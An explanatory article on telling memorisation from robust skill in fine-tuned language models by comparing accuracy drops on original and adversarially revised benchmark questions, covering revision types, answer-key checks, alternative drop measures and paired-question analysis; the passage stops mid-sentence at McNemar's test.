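# Testing whether a fine-tuned model is robust or has memorised: accuracy drops between original and adversarially revised benchmarks

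## The test and what it is meant to show

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The score is usually accuracy, the percentage of questions the model gets right. Many benchmarks are public, which lets different groups compare results but also puts the questions and answers on the web, where developers gather much of their training data.

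Developers usually train a language model to predict text from a huge general collection, then fine-tune it. *Industrial-Instruction* (Bakhtiari, Bashiri and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning as adapting a model to a task or domain by continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset. Fine-tuning can work by imitation, where the model learns to reproduce worked examples, or by reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and is rewarded for good ones. The base model is the model just before the fine-tuning under study, so it may already have been through earlier rounds of fine-tuning.

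### Why a high score needs explaining

In a typical case, Lin, Patel and Constantinides (2025) of IBM fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on roughly 6,000 machine-written questions with worked reasoning. They report in *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* that the model's accuracy rose from 40% to 51% on FailureSensorIQ, a benchmark of 2,667 multiple-choice questions about which sensors reveal which faults in industrial machines.

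The model may have learned something about pumps and turbines, or it may be recalling answers because some of the test questions, or close copies of them, were in its training data. The training questions here were newly generated, but both they and the benchmark draw on ISO standards for industrial equipment, so near copies are plausible.

A good part of the improvement may also come from the model learning to choose a single option. Lin and colleagues count an answer as correct only if the model picks exactly one. The model named several options, including the right one, on 20% of the questions before fine-tuning and 11% afterwards. That fall of 9 points is close to the whole gain of 11 points.

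Researchers disagree about how much of this happens. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) treats it as a pivotal question whether models fine-tuned by imitation memorise or generalise. A popular view is that models memorise when trained by imitation and generalise when trained by reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) traces this view to a 2025 study on synthetic tasks. It objects that many of the comparisons behind the view used short training runs, uneven data or small, early models. Settling the question requires a measurement that can distinguish memorisation from generalisation, and the accuracy drop on revised questions is one candidate.

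### The two-by-two design

The test runs a base model and its fine-tuned version on two sets of questions, the original benchmark and an adversarial revision of it. The revision is adversarial because it alters each question, for example by rewording it or changing its numbers, to mislead a model that relies on having seen the original. A competent solver should still be able to answer the revised questions.

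Suppose the benchmark has four options per question, so that blind guessing scores 25%, and the results come out like this:

| | Original set | Revised set | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 70% | 50% | 20 points |
| Fine-tuned model | 90% | 75% | 15 points |

Each model's accuracy drop is its score on the original set minus its score on the revised set. Analysts also express the drop as a share of the original score, which can rank models differently. The difference of drops is the base model's drop minus the fine-tuned model's, which here is 5 points. Comparing the two models on each set gives the same figure, because fine-tuning added 20 points on the original questions and 25 on the revised ones. A positive difference therefore means that fine-tuning improved accuracy more on the revised questions than on the original ones, which is why people find the result reassuring.

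The usual inference then runs as follows:

1. A model that has only memorised an answer should fail once the question changes, because what it stored no longer fits.
2. So the more a model's original score rests on memory, the more accuracy it should lose on the revised set.
3. The fine-tuned model lost 15 points and the base model lost 20.
4. So the fine-tuned model relies on memory no more than the base model does, and its gain reflects something it learned.

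People often shorten the last step to "it did not memorise", which is stronger than the comparison allows even if everything before it holds.

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, call the idea behind the first step the Perturbation Sensitivity Hypothesis. To illustrate it, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, complete two texts from increasingly corrupted input. Its performance fell abruptly on a Shakespeare poem it had memorised, but gradually on a BBC text too recent to be in its training data. A benchmark with one revised version gives only two points on such a curve, so it measures how far the score fell but not how suddenly. Djiré and colleagues also allow that a score may fall steeply because the model never learned enough to solve the changed version.

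The hypothesis has some experimental support. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compares a normally fine-tuned model with an over-memorised one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The over-memorised model did better on unaltered prompts, but scored 1.7 points lower on average than the normal model when the researchers appended a harmless phrase such as "First, let's tackle this step by step together". A difference of 1.7 points is small, however, for a test meant to detect memorisation.

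### Three ways to get a question right

An invented question makes the vocabulary concrete.

> *Original:* A train travels at 60 kilometres an hour for 3 hours. How far does it go? (A) 20 km (B) 63 km (C) 180 km (D) 57 km
>
> *Revised:* A train travels at 60 kilometres an hour. It leaves at 2 p.m. and arrives at 6 p.m. How far does it go? (A) 240 km (B) 15 km (C) 180 km (D) 64 km

Memorisation means answering a question correctly because the training data contained it or a near copy, without having a skill that also works on changed questions. A model that has memorised the original question picks C, 180 km. It is likely to pick C again on the revised question, where the right answer is A.

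A model is robust if it still answers correctly when a question changes in ways that a competent solver could handle. For example, when asked how far a train travels, a robust model works out that the journey takes four hours, multiplies by the train's speed, and picks 240 km.

A shortcut is a surface cue that predicts the right answer in a dataset without the reasoning the question is meant to test. Here, the wrong options come from adding, subtracting or dividing where the solver should multiply, so the right answer is the largest option. A model that has learned this cue chooses 180 km in the original and 240 km in the revision without calculating either distance. Like the robust model, it loses no accuracy, so the revision detects only the memoriser. Replacing 64 km with 300 km in the revised options would reveal the shortcut, because the largest option would then be wrong.

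This revision changes the meaning of the question, so the recalled answer becomes wrong. Other revisions change only the wording. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses both kinds and sets out what to expect from each. When the meaning changes, a model that has memorised the answer should keep giving it. When only the wording changes, a reasoning model should perform as before, whereas a memorising model may fail. It may also succeed, because a model can recognise a lightly paraphrased question and recall the answer.

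### What the inference takes for granted

The argument from a smaller drop to real learning depends on premises that its users rarely spell out.

The test assumes that the revision disrupts only memory. In the IBM study, the researchers had another model paraphrase the benchmark questions, and the paraphrased version also put the answer options before the question. The base model's accuracy fell from 40% to about 14%. FailureSensorIQ questions have two to five options, and blind guessing would score about 28%, so the base model did far worse than chance. Memory loss cannot explain that, since a model that remembered none of the questions could still guess. The new layout probably stopped it from giving a single usable answer. The fine-tuned model lost 19 points on average over two revisions, and the paraphrase was the more damaging of the two. Comparing that average with the base model's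 26-point loss on the paraphrase alone would therefore make the fine-tuning look better than it should.

Bakhtiari and colleagues found a more extreme case on the same benchmark. They fine-tuned two versions of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, on questions generated from Panasonic's technical documents. Anthropic's Claude wrote the questions for one version, and a larger Qwen model wrote them for the other. The base model scored 34% on the original FailureSensorIQ questions, the Claude-trained version 49.6% and the Qwen-trained version 27%. All three scored 0% on the revised questions, so each model's drop equals its original score and is not evidence of either robustness or memorisation. Under the usual inference, the Qwen-trained version would still count as robust, because it dropped 27 points against the base model's 34, and the Claude-trained version would count as a memoriser.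 Bakhtiari and colleagues attribute the zeros to brittleness in the underlying Qwen model. Random guessing would normally get a few questions right, so a fault in the answer format or the grading also seems possible.

The test also assumes that everything apart from memory affects both models equally. Fine-tuning makes this doubtful, because a fine-tuned model has usually practised the kind of task used in the test. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) examines models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B that beat it by about 27% on average when tested directly. When the models were familiarised with the task before the test, most of the gap disappeared, although one family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent lead. If practice with the task accounts for that much of the original scores, it could easily help a fine-tuned model keep its accuracy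 when the questions change.

Memorisation and skill can occur together, although the test assumes that evidence of one is evidence against the other. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) finds both in the same set of fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Meditron-7B, a medical model, from 27% to 47% on held-out questions from the MedQA exam benchmark, so it had learned something that carried over. Models fine-tuned on the medical benchmarks also reproduced answer options from their training data significantly more often than their baselines did. *Memory Dial* (2026) uses a training method that adjusts the pressure to memorise. Accuracy on unseen questions stayed stable at full pressure, and the effect on robustness was inconclusive. Memorisation and skill are also hard to separate because, as *MATH-Perturb* (2025) observes, models also memorise solution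 techniques and apply them where they no longer fit.

The running example shows why these premises matter. The fine-tuned model could have enough real skill to score 75% on either set and have memorised the answers to another 15% of the original questions, giving it 90% on the original set and 75% on the revised one. The base model could have memorised nothing and lose its 20 points because it handles unfamiliar wording badly. The scores would be the same as those in the table, but only the fine-tuned model, which has the smaller drop, would have memorised any answers.

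### Minerva and later checks

*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) reports an early and influential check of this kind on Minerva, a Google model for mathematics and science. The researchers built Minerva by further training PaLM, an existing Google model, on 38.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of mathematical web pages and research papers. This raised the 62-billion-parameter version's accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of 12,000 middle- and high-school problems, from 4.4% to 27.6%. The researchers asked whether such a large gain reflected "genuine analytic capability or instead rote memorization".

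The researchers randomly chose twenty MATH problems that the model had answered correctly by majority vote over many attempts. They edited these by hand, slightly rewording them in one test and changing the numbers in another, and compared the share of correct attempts before and after. Accuracy on the two versions was correlated, with "no clear bias in favor of the original formulation", which they took to suggest minimal memorisation. Two other checks supported this interpretation. A search of the mathematical web pages for 100 of the problems the model solved most confidently found no matching question, and accuracy held up when the researchers discarded generated solutions that closely resembled the official ones.

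Twenty problems is a very small sample. However, they were chosen from problems the model had already solved, and some of those successes will have depended on lucky wording. This makes a drop more likely, so the lack of a clear one is slightly stronger evidence against memorisation than it seems. Lewkowycz and colleagues compared Minerva's results on the modified problems only with its own earlier results, and did not report PaLM's accuracy on them. PaLM's accuracy was 4.4%, so it would have had little room to fall.

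Many current checks compare several finished models without including a base model. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) makes such a comparison on 89 coding tasks whose requirements or starting code had changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, which the paper presents as a sign of overfitting to familiar tasks. Adding a base model would not necessarily provide a clean point of comparison. The paper also reports that one public base model, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, could write out 96% of the problems in the coding benchmark HumanEval together with their reference solutions.

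Developers also use revised questions to defend their own scores. Anthropic's 2026 system card for its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a check on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. After a text search found most of the benchmark's question-and-answer pairs in the training data, staff rewrote 100 items by hand. One rewritten item, for example, asked for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Claude Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewritten items than on the originals, and Anthropic concluded that memorisation contributed little. This conclusion depends on the rewritten items being about as hard as the originals, which Anthropic says they were. For another benchmark, MMMU-Pro, Anthropic found too few questions that it could readily rewrite at equal difficulty, and it left the results out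 of the system card.

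## How benchmark questions are revised

Researchers revise benchmark questions in five main ways, and a model that has memorised the originals should respond differently to each. The table shows each revision applied to the earlier question about a train that travels at 60 kilometres an hour for 3 hours, with the options 20, 63, 180 and 57 km.

| Revision | Revised question | Right answer | What a memoriser should do |
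|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | How far does a train get in 3 hours at 60 kilometres an hour? | 180 km | Succeed if it recognises the question, otherwise perhaps fail |
| New names or numbers | A coach travels at 50 kilometres an hour for 5 hours. How far does it go? | 250 km | Fail if it stored the answer, succeed if it stored the method |
| Edit that defeats the method | A train speeds up steadily from a standstill and reaches 60 kilometres an hour after 4 hours. How far does it go? | 120 km | Recall 180 km, or multiply speed by time and get 240 km |
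| None of the others | The original question, with "None of the other answers" in place of 180 km | None of the other answers | Look for 180 km, not find it, and pick a wrong option |
| Contradictory question | A train travels 60 kilometres in 3 hours. How far does it go in one hour? | 20 km | Pick 180 km, which is still among the options |

### Rewording the question

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) tests two degrees of rewording on MMLU, a public benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. GPT-4o paraphrased each question and also wrote a version that referred indirectly to the person or thing it was about. For instance, a question about Marie Curie might mention only the first woman to win a Nobel Prize. The paper assumes that a model relying purely on reasoning would lose no accuracy on either version. This is reasonable for the paraphrase, but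 the indirect version also requires the model to identify who or what is meant, so a model could lose accuracy there without having memorised anything.

*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) compares two trivial rewordings of school mathematics problems: swapping the characters' names, and writing "$5" as "5 dollars". Changing the number format disrupted all three tested models more than changing the names did. Both edits alter the published text without changing the answer, so the difference probably has more to do with how models process numbers than with memory.

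In *LASTINGBENCH*, Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested rewording on benchmarks that supply long passages to read before each question. On one of these, 2WikiMQA, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 83% to 50% when GPT-4o rephrased the questions, which they take as a sign of memorisation. But Qwen3-8B could answer only 27% of the questions without the passages, so losing all of those answers would not account for a fall of 33 points. GPT-4o could answer 35% without the passages, yet its score did not fall after the rephrasing, and Microsoft's Phi-4 improved from 63% to 80%. Because scores moved this far in both directions, the rephrasing probably changed the clarity of the questions as well as their familiarity.

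### Changing the numbers or the method

Changing the names or numbers in a question usually changes the answer but not the method for finding it. Researchers can automate these changes by turning a problem into a template and filling in new values, and they generate logic puzzles in a similar way. A model that memorised only the original answer should fail the revised question, but one that memorised the solution steps may pass by applying them to the new numbers.

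*MATH-Perturb* tests for both memorised answers and memorised methods. It uses 279 problems from the hardest level of MATH. Twelve PhD students wrote a simple and a hard version of each, editing as little as possible and making sure the answer changed. The simple version can be solved with the same method as the original. The hard version looks almost as similar to the original, but that method no longer works.

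One original problem is to find the probability that three people chosen at random from ten sitting around a table are in consecutive seats. The answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a set order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second speaker must therefore sit in the middle, which cuts the probability to 1/36.

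The researchers tested 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Some of the scores were:

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

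Most models lost little accuracy on the simple versions. In an earlier project that put new numbers into MATH problems, models had lost 58% to 80% of their accuracy, and *MATH-Perturb* treats the smaller losses as a sign of progress.

MetaMath-13B is the exception. Developers may train on MATH's training split but are supposed to keep its test split out of training. MetaMath scored 32% on original problems from the training split and 7% on their simple versions. On the test split, it scored 5% on the originals and 8% on the simple versions. The model had evidently learned many training problems in a way that did not carry over when the numbers changed. Its overall drop of 14 points does not show how much the two splits differ.

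Every model lost accuracy on the hard versions, by between 5 and 32 points. Not all of this loss can be attributed to memorisation, because the hard versions also require more advanced mathematics. To separate the causes, the researchers inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. These figures are rough because the researchers read so few cases.

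In these errors, the model typically applied a technique that suited the original problem without checking whether it suited the new one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, treated the order of speakers in the seating problem as irrelevant and answered 1/12. In another case, the original problem asked for all the integers that satisfy an equation and the hard version asked for only the smallest, but o1-mini gave two integers. In 20 repeated attempts, Claude solved the seating problem half the time and o1-mini solved the integer problem three times out of four, so both models were able to solve these problems but were sometimes prevented from doing so by applying the old technique.

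The researchers also placed the original problem and its solution in the prompt. This helped nearly every model on the simple versions. On the hard versions, o1-mini solved 24 problems it had failed before and failed 24 it had solved, which left its score unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 57 problems and lost 27. Familiarity with an original can therefore help on some revised questions and mislead on others, and a net change in accuracy hides both effects.

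### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced the right option in multiple-choice questions with "None of the other answers", which becomes the right answer. The memorised answer is no longer available, and the solver has to reject every other option. They expected a model that relies on association to do worse than chance, because exam writers often include such an option but seldom make it the right one. Because the same option is right every time, the revision also changes the distribution of answers.

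They applied it to 13,346 MMLU questions and to UNED-Access 2024, a set of 1,003 unpublished Spanish university-entrance questions, with both sets in English and Spanish. Relative to their original scores, the 16 models' accuracy fell by an average of 57% on English MMLU and about 50% on UNED-Access. On English MMLU, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%, and GPT-3.5-Turbo from 66% to 9%, far below the 25% expected from guessing.

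Sánchez Salido and colleagues conclude that the models with the largest drops are most likely to be answering from memory. Their best evidence is that models lost more accuracy on the public dataset than on the other, although the two also differ in subject and difficulty. They also report that models lost more on questions in their original language than on translations, which are less likely to have been in the training data. However, their averages show slightly larger losses on the translations. On MMLU, written in English, models lost 56.9% in English and 58.4% in Spanish. On UNED-Access, written in Spanish, they lost 49.8% in Spanish and 50.2% in English. These differences are too small to support a conclusion either way.

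Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose a smaller share of their accuracy. The correlation between original accuracy and drop was −0.47 on English MMLU (not statistically significant), −0.59 on Spanish MMLU, −0.60 on English UNED-Access and −0.78 on Spanish UNED-Access. Fine-tuning usually raises the original score, so if this pattern holds, a fine-tuned model would probably show a smaller proportional drop than its base model whether or not it had memorised anything. One exception to the pattern is DeepSeek-R1-70B, which had the smallest proportional loss of any model on English MMLU although it started at only 72% and fell to 60%.

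Other groups have found similar drops. *BSBench* (2025) replaced the right option with "There is no correct answer" in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and scores fell by about 50% on average. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) reports a test that deleted the right option and told models they could answer "none". The eleven newer models tested still chose a wrong option on 12% to 98% of the questions, depending on the model.

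### Making the old answer wrong

A contradictory question keeps the setting of the original but asks something that conflicts with it. Unlike in a problem given new numbers, the old answer still appears in the answer options or in an accompanying text. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) describes a method for multiple-choice questions in which a language model rewrites the question so that a neighbouring option becomes the only correct one. The model leaves the options and their order unchanged and keeps the difficulty close to the original.

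Fang and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each question to contradict the original, and left their long passages unchanged. Some of the new questions had no answer, so the models could reply "I don't know". On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining facts from several documents, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer to 40% of the contradictory questions, Qwen2.5-32B to 37%, GPT-4o to 18% and DeepSeek-V3 to 13%.

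The researchers also kept the question and changed the passage. DeepSeek-R1 located the sentences that supported the answer, and a model rewrote them to support a different one, such as "Mars" instead of "Dubai". A model that relies on memory rather than the passage should still give the old answer. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 69% to 45% and DeepSeek-V3's from about 71% to 42%. When the researchers substituted random answers instead of deliberately contrary ones, the two models scored 49% and 50%. Most of the fall therefore came from changing the answer, whether or not the new one was deliberately contrary. Some of it may also reflect the choice of questions, since the published procedure selects any question whose rephrased version DeepSeek-R1 gets wrong, whether or not the question was memorised.

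Riddles offer better evidence that memory causes this kind of failure. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares nine models on genuine riddles and on altered versions for which the well-known answer is wrong. The researchers measured memory separately, by giving each model the first 40% of a genuine riddle's words and checking how closely it reproduced the rest. When recall was one standard deviation better, the odds of a right answer were 43% higher on the genuine riddle and 24% lower on the altered one. General ability would not explain these opposite effects, because a more capable model should do better on both versions.

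### Counting how often the old answer returns

A fall in accuracy shows only that a model gave more wrong answers. The model may have misread the new wording, made an arithmetic slip or found the revised question harder. If it was instead repeating a memorised answer, its wrong answer should match the correct answer to the original question.

Suppose two models each fall from 80% to 60% accuracy on 100 contradictory questions with four options, so each makes 40 errors. If the first model spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, it will give the old answer about 13 times by chance. If the second gives the old answer 32 times, it shows much stronger signs of memorisation despite the same drop in accuracy. When questions have no options, the probability of giving the old answer by chance is usually close to zero, so even a few repeated answers are informative.

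In *DS-1000*, Lai, Li and colleagues (2022) tested Codex, an OpenAI programming model, on 20 problems from a collection whose solutions people had copied thousands of times on the code-sharing site GitHub. Codex solved 72.5% of the original problems, 50.8% after rewording, and 23.6% after edits that changed the required solution but not the difficulty, such as asking for the minimum instead of the maximum. After these last edits, Codex gave the solution to the original problem in 36% of cases, more often than it gave the correct one.

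Repeating an old answer does not prove that a model has memorised it, though. A model that misreads the question about the train covering 60 kilometres in 3 hours may multiply the two numbers and answer 180 km without having seen the original. In Fang and colleagues' test, the passages still contained the old answer, so misreading could also lead a model to repeat it, and their figures suggest that this happened. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 answered the most HotpotQA questions correctly without the passages, 41% and 39%, yet they repeated old answers less than most of the other models. Qwen2.5-32B and Phi-4 each answered 27% correctly without the passages but repeated the old answer on 37% and 34% of the contradictory questions. Researchers could measure how much repetition to expect from misreading alone by writing new pairs of questions, showing models only the second of each pair, and counting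 how often they give the answer to the first.

A model that rarely repeats the old answer may still have memorised its training problems. MetaMath-13B failed to generalise from its training problems to versions with new numbers, yet it repeated the old answer in only 13 of its 258 errors on the simple versions. It could have remembered the solution steps and made a mistake when applying them to the new numbers. On the hard versions, o1-mini repeated the old answer in 9 of its 60 errors, and for most models the share was below 10%. Based on a reading of the responses, *MATH-Perturb* concludes that models rarely recited stored text and more often overlooked a changed condition and solved the original problem.

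The count also depends on whether the grader can read the answer. *MatheMagic* (2025) changes the rules of arithmetic and records how often models still give the standard result, which was more often than chance would explain. For one model, unreadable answers fell from 64% with no worked examples in the prompt to 22% with 32 examples. Its rate of standard-arithmetic answers also peaked at 32 examples, but part of this apparent rise in reliance on memory came from the rise in readable answers.

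### Checking the revised questions

Every revision that changes the answer needs a new answer key, and mistakes in the key look like model failures. Even small edits are slow. To turn a "minimum" problem into a "maximum" one, Lai and colleagues had to change every related word in the question, the surrounding code, the reference solution and the tests used for grading. At least three experts reviewed each problem. The team also required the grader to reject programs known to be wrong, such as solutions to altered versions of the problem, because a grader that accepted those could not tell the versions apart.

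For *MATH-Perturb*, a second annotator independently verified each answer. The researchers then re-examined every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. This last step is biased in o1-mini's favour, because it would miss any wrong answer in the key that o1-mini also gave, and each such error would raise that model's score.

A revised question also needs exactly one defensible answer, and automatic methods may not ensure this. Sánchez Salido and colleagues used a script to remove questions that already had an option such as "all of the above", but a script like that cannot check whether the remaining options are really wrong. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) applied the same revision to 100 questions from the medical exam benchmark MedQA and had a clinician check each one. Only the 68 questions for which "None of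 the other answers" was right went into the test set. Medical questions often ask for the best next step, so when the best option is removed, the second best may be a good answer. If the other 32 questions had been kept, a doctor with perfect knowledge could have been marked wrong on up to 32 of the 100.

On the 68 questions that remained after the clinician's check, accuracy still fell from 93% to 84% for DeepSeek-R1 and from 81% to 43% for Llama-3.3-70B. So faulty questions do not explain the whole drop, at least in medicine. Testing people on the revised questions would show how much accuracy a competent solver loses, but Sánchez Salido and colleagues leave that to future work.

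Because expert review is expensive, Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, looked for a way to narrow down which questions need it. They replaced every wrong option with a city name, which should make the right answer obvious. If models still answer incorrectly, the question may be flawed. Accuracy on samples of 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks rose to between 98.5% and 99.7%, and the researchers reviewed 30 remaining failures by hand.

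Nine of the 30 cases pointed to possible faults in the benchmark. In one, the answer key listed destruction of the ozone layer as a biotic factor (a living influence on a population), when the correct option was a reduction in animals' food. In another, spreadsheet software had changed the fraction 1/6 to the date "6-Jan". The other 21 were side effects of the method. For example, "Paris" is a valid answer to a question asking which option is *not* part of an atom, and "Tokyo" is a sensible answer to a question about where to go for blowfish.

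Song and Park compared the flags with an expert review of 373 of their MMLU questions, which had found nine faulty ones. The city-name method flagged two of the nine and no other questions. Adding a language model to check for unclear wording raised the number found to four, but also produced seven false alarms.

Because the method replaces the supposedly wrong options with city names, it cannot detect when one of them is also right. This is the main fault to worry about in "none of the others" questions, so an expert still has to read their options.

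## How the accuracy drop is calculated and tested

In the running example, the base model's accuracy fell from 70% to 50% and the fine-tuned model's fell from 90% to 75%. The fine-tuned model lost fewer points, but some other ways of expressing the loss make the base model look more robust.

### Five measures of the same loss

| Measure | Calculation | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Revised score at which the fine-tuned model would tie |
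|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | Original score − revised score | 20 points | 15 points | 70% |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop ÷ original score | 29% | 17% | 64% |
| Retention above chance | (Revised score − 25%) ÷ (original score − 25%) | 56% | 77% | 61% |
| Ratio of error rates | Revised error rate ÷ original error rate | 1.67 | 2.5 | 83% |
| Fall in log-odds | Original log-odds − revised log-odds | 0.85 | 1.10 | 79% |

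Random guessing would get about 25% of the questions right because each has four options. The odds are the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The base model's odds fall from 2.33 to 1, and the fine-tuned model's odds fall from 9 to 3.

For each measure, the last column gives the score on the revised benchmark at which the fine-tuned model would have matched the base model. The fine-tuned model's actual score of 75% is higher than this score for the absolute drop, the relative drop and retention, but lower for the error ratio and the log-odds.

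The measures give different results because each suits a different explanation of the accuracy loss. If the new wording causes each model to fail on the same share of the questions it could otherwise solve, a stronger model loses more correct answers, and the relative drop is a fair comparison. Retention works the same way but excludes the correct answers a model could get by guessing.

Now suppose the drop comes entirely from memorisation. Each model can solve some share of the questions by skill and has memorised a random share of the originals, which helps only on questions it could not otherwise solve. The base model solves 50% by skill, so memorising 40% of the originals adds 20 points (40% of the other 50%). The fine-tuned model solves 75% by skill and gains 15 points on the remaining 25%, so it must have memorised 60%. If this explanation is right, the fine-tuned model has memorised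 more of the benchmark despite its smaller drop. The error ratio is consistent with this, because a model that has memorised 60% of the originals makes 40% as many errors on them as on the revisions.

Measuring the accuracy drop as a fall in log-odds suits a revision that makes every question harder by the same amount. Exam designers often put ability and difficulty on a log-odds scale. On this scale, if the questions start out equally hard, the same increase in difficulty lowers every test-taker's log-odds of answering correctly by the same amount.

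The four scores cannot show which explanation is right. Running reference models on both sets can help by showing how much accuracy an uncontaminated model would lose. Researchers should also choose their measure before they see the results, because in a case like this they could otherwise choose one to support either conclusion.

The same conflict appears in real results. In *VAR-MATH*, Yao, Cheng and Tan (2025) turned competition problems into templates and tested models on versions with new numbers. On AMC23, a set of problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions, the base model Qwen2.5-32B fell from 33.4% to 27.4%. DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by reinforcement learning, fell from 92.3% to 85.7%. The base model lost slightly fewer points (6.0 against 6.6) but a much larger share of its score (18% against 7%). Its error rate grew by a factor of 1.09, while the trained model's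 grew by a factor of 1.86.

There is no standard correction for a model's starting score either. In the "none of the others" tests, higher-scoring models tended to lose a smaller share of their accuracy. But in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025) found that larger and higher-scoring models tended to lose more on reworded MMLU questions.

### Floors and ceilings

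Memorisation is hard to detect from an accuracy drop when scores are near 100% or near chance. A model that can solve 95% of a benchmark by skill gains at most 5 points from memorising the answers, so its drop will be small whether or not it has memorised them. Fine-tuning usually moves a model's score towards 100%, which makes a small drop less informative for the fine-tuned model than for its base model.

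A weak base model has few right answers to lose, so its accuracy can't drop far. Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that low-scoring models seldom had a statistically significant drop. They suggest that these models had less room to get worse, and that small models such as Llama 1B memorise fewer superficial patterns. Either cause would produce the same small drops.

The clearest floor effect is in the results of Bakhtiari and colleagues, whose base model and two fine-tuned versions all scored 0% on the revised FailureSensorIQ questions, so the relative drop is 100% for all three and the fall in log-odds is infinite. Retention is meaningless for the version trained on Qwen's questions, because its original score of 27% was slightly below chance.

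A score of zero is also too low to believably measure what the models knew, because blind guessing would score about 28%. Even on a sample of 50 questions, a random guesser would get every one wrong about once in ten million attempts.

Bakhtiari and colleagues scored the models with the benchmark's own evaluation program. The program worked for at least one other model, RAG-Instruct-Llama3-8B, which scored 28% on the original questions and 33% on the revised ones. In the benchmark's published results, no model scored below 11% on the revised set, and Qwen2.5-7B, an older relative of the model that scored zero, scored 28%.

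The answer labels are one possible cause of the zero scores. *FailureSensorIQ* (Constantinides, Patel and colleagues, 2025) made its revised set by reordering the options, changing their labels from A, B, C to P, Q, R, and having a language model reword the questions. A model that kept answering with the old letters would score zero even if it identified every correct option. Fine-tuning on questions with options labelled A to E may have encouraged this, but that would not explain the base model's zero.

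Some answers may also have been unreadable. The benchmark's leaderboard on Hugging Face expects the reasoning steps and the answer in a fixed format on a single line. For their own Panasonic benchmark, Bakhtiari and colleagues used a program to find each model's final answer and correct common formatting mistakes. They do not report how many FailureSensorIQ answers were unreadable.

The Hugging Face model card for *industrial-instruction-qwen4b* repeats the 0% result and notes that the training data contained no paraphrased questions. That might explain a low score, but it is unlikely to explain one so far below random guessing.

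Other results on the benchmark show how much the format can affect accuracy. Llama 4 Scout lost 21.6 points when Constantinides and colleagues changed only the order and labelling of the options, and 24.6 when they also reworded the questions. o3-mini lost 0.6 and 5.2 points, respectively. *Transduction is All You Need for Structured Data Workflows* (2025) reports stable performance on both revisions with structured prompts. Until someone reads the Qwen models' raw answers to find out what went wrong, it is safer to treat the three zeros as missing data.

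### Matching each question with its revision

Overall accuracy does not show whether a model failed the same questions in both sets. Because each revised question has an original, researchers can sort the pairs into four groups. The published scores for OpenAI's o1 on FailureSensorIQ give this table:

| | Right on revised question | Wrong on revised question |
|---|---|---|
| **Right on original** | 44.2% | 16.2% |
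| **Wrong on original** | 5.6% | 34.0% |

The model answered 16.2% of the questions correctly only in the original version and 5.6% only in the revised version, so its accuracy dropped by 10.6 points. It answered 44.2% correctly in both versions, and its revised accuracy was 49.8%. *FailureSensorIQ* mistakenly treats the 44.2% as revised accuracy in its discussion. Calculating the drop from that figure would give 16.2 points.

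*PertEval*, by Li, Hu and colleagues, uses "consistent accuracy", the share of questions a model answers correctly in both the original and revised versions, as a measure of real knowledge. It reports that GPT-4's ordinary MMLU score overestimated its knowledge by 25.8 points. But if a model's answers vary between attempts, its consistent accuracy would be lower than its ordinary score even if the revision had no effect. For example, a model with an independent 80% chance of answering each version correctly would score 80% on both sets but get both versions of a question right only 64% of the time.

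Grading rules can also make a model's score differ between the original and revised versions of a question. The FailureSensorIQ prompt does not specify how many options are correct, and a model gets no credit if it chooses the right option along with a wrong one. The share of questions on which o1 did this rose from 11.2% to 23.6% after the revision, an increase larger than its total drop in accuracy. Li and colleagues likewise attribute most of the decline they found to models choosing extra wrong options.

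McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, checks whether losses outnumber gains by more than chance would explain. If a model loses *b* questions and gains *c*, the test statistic is

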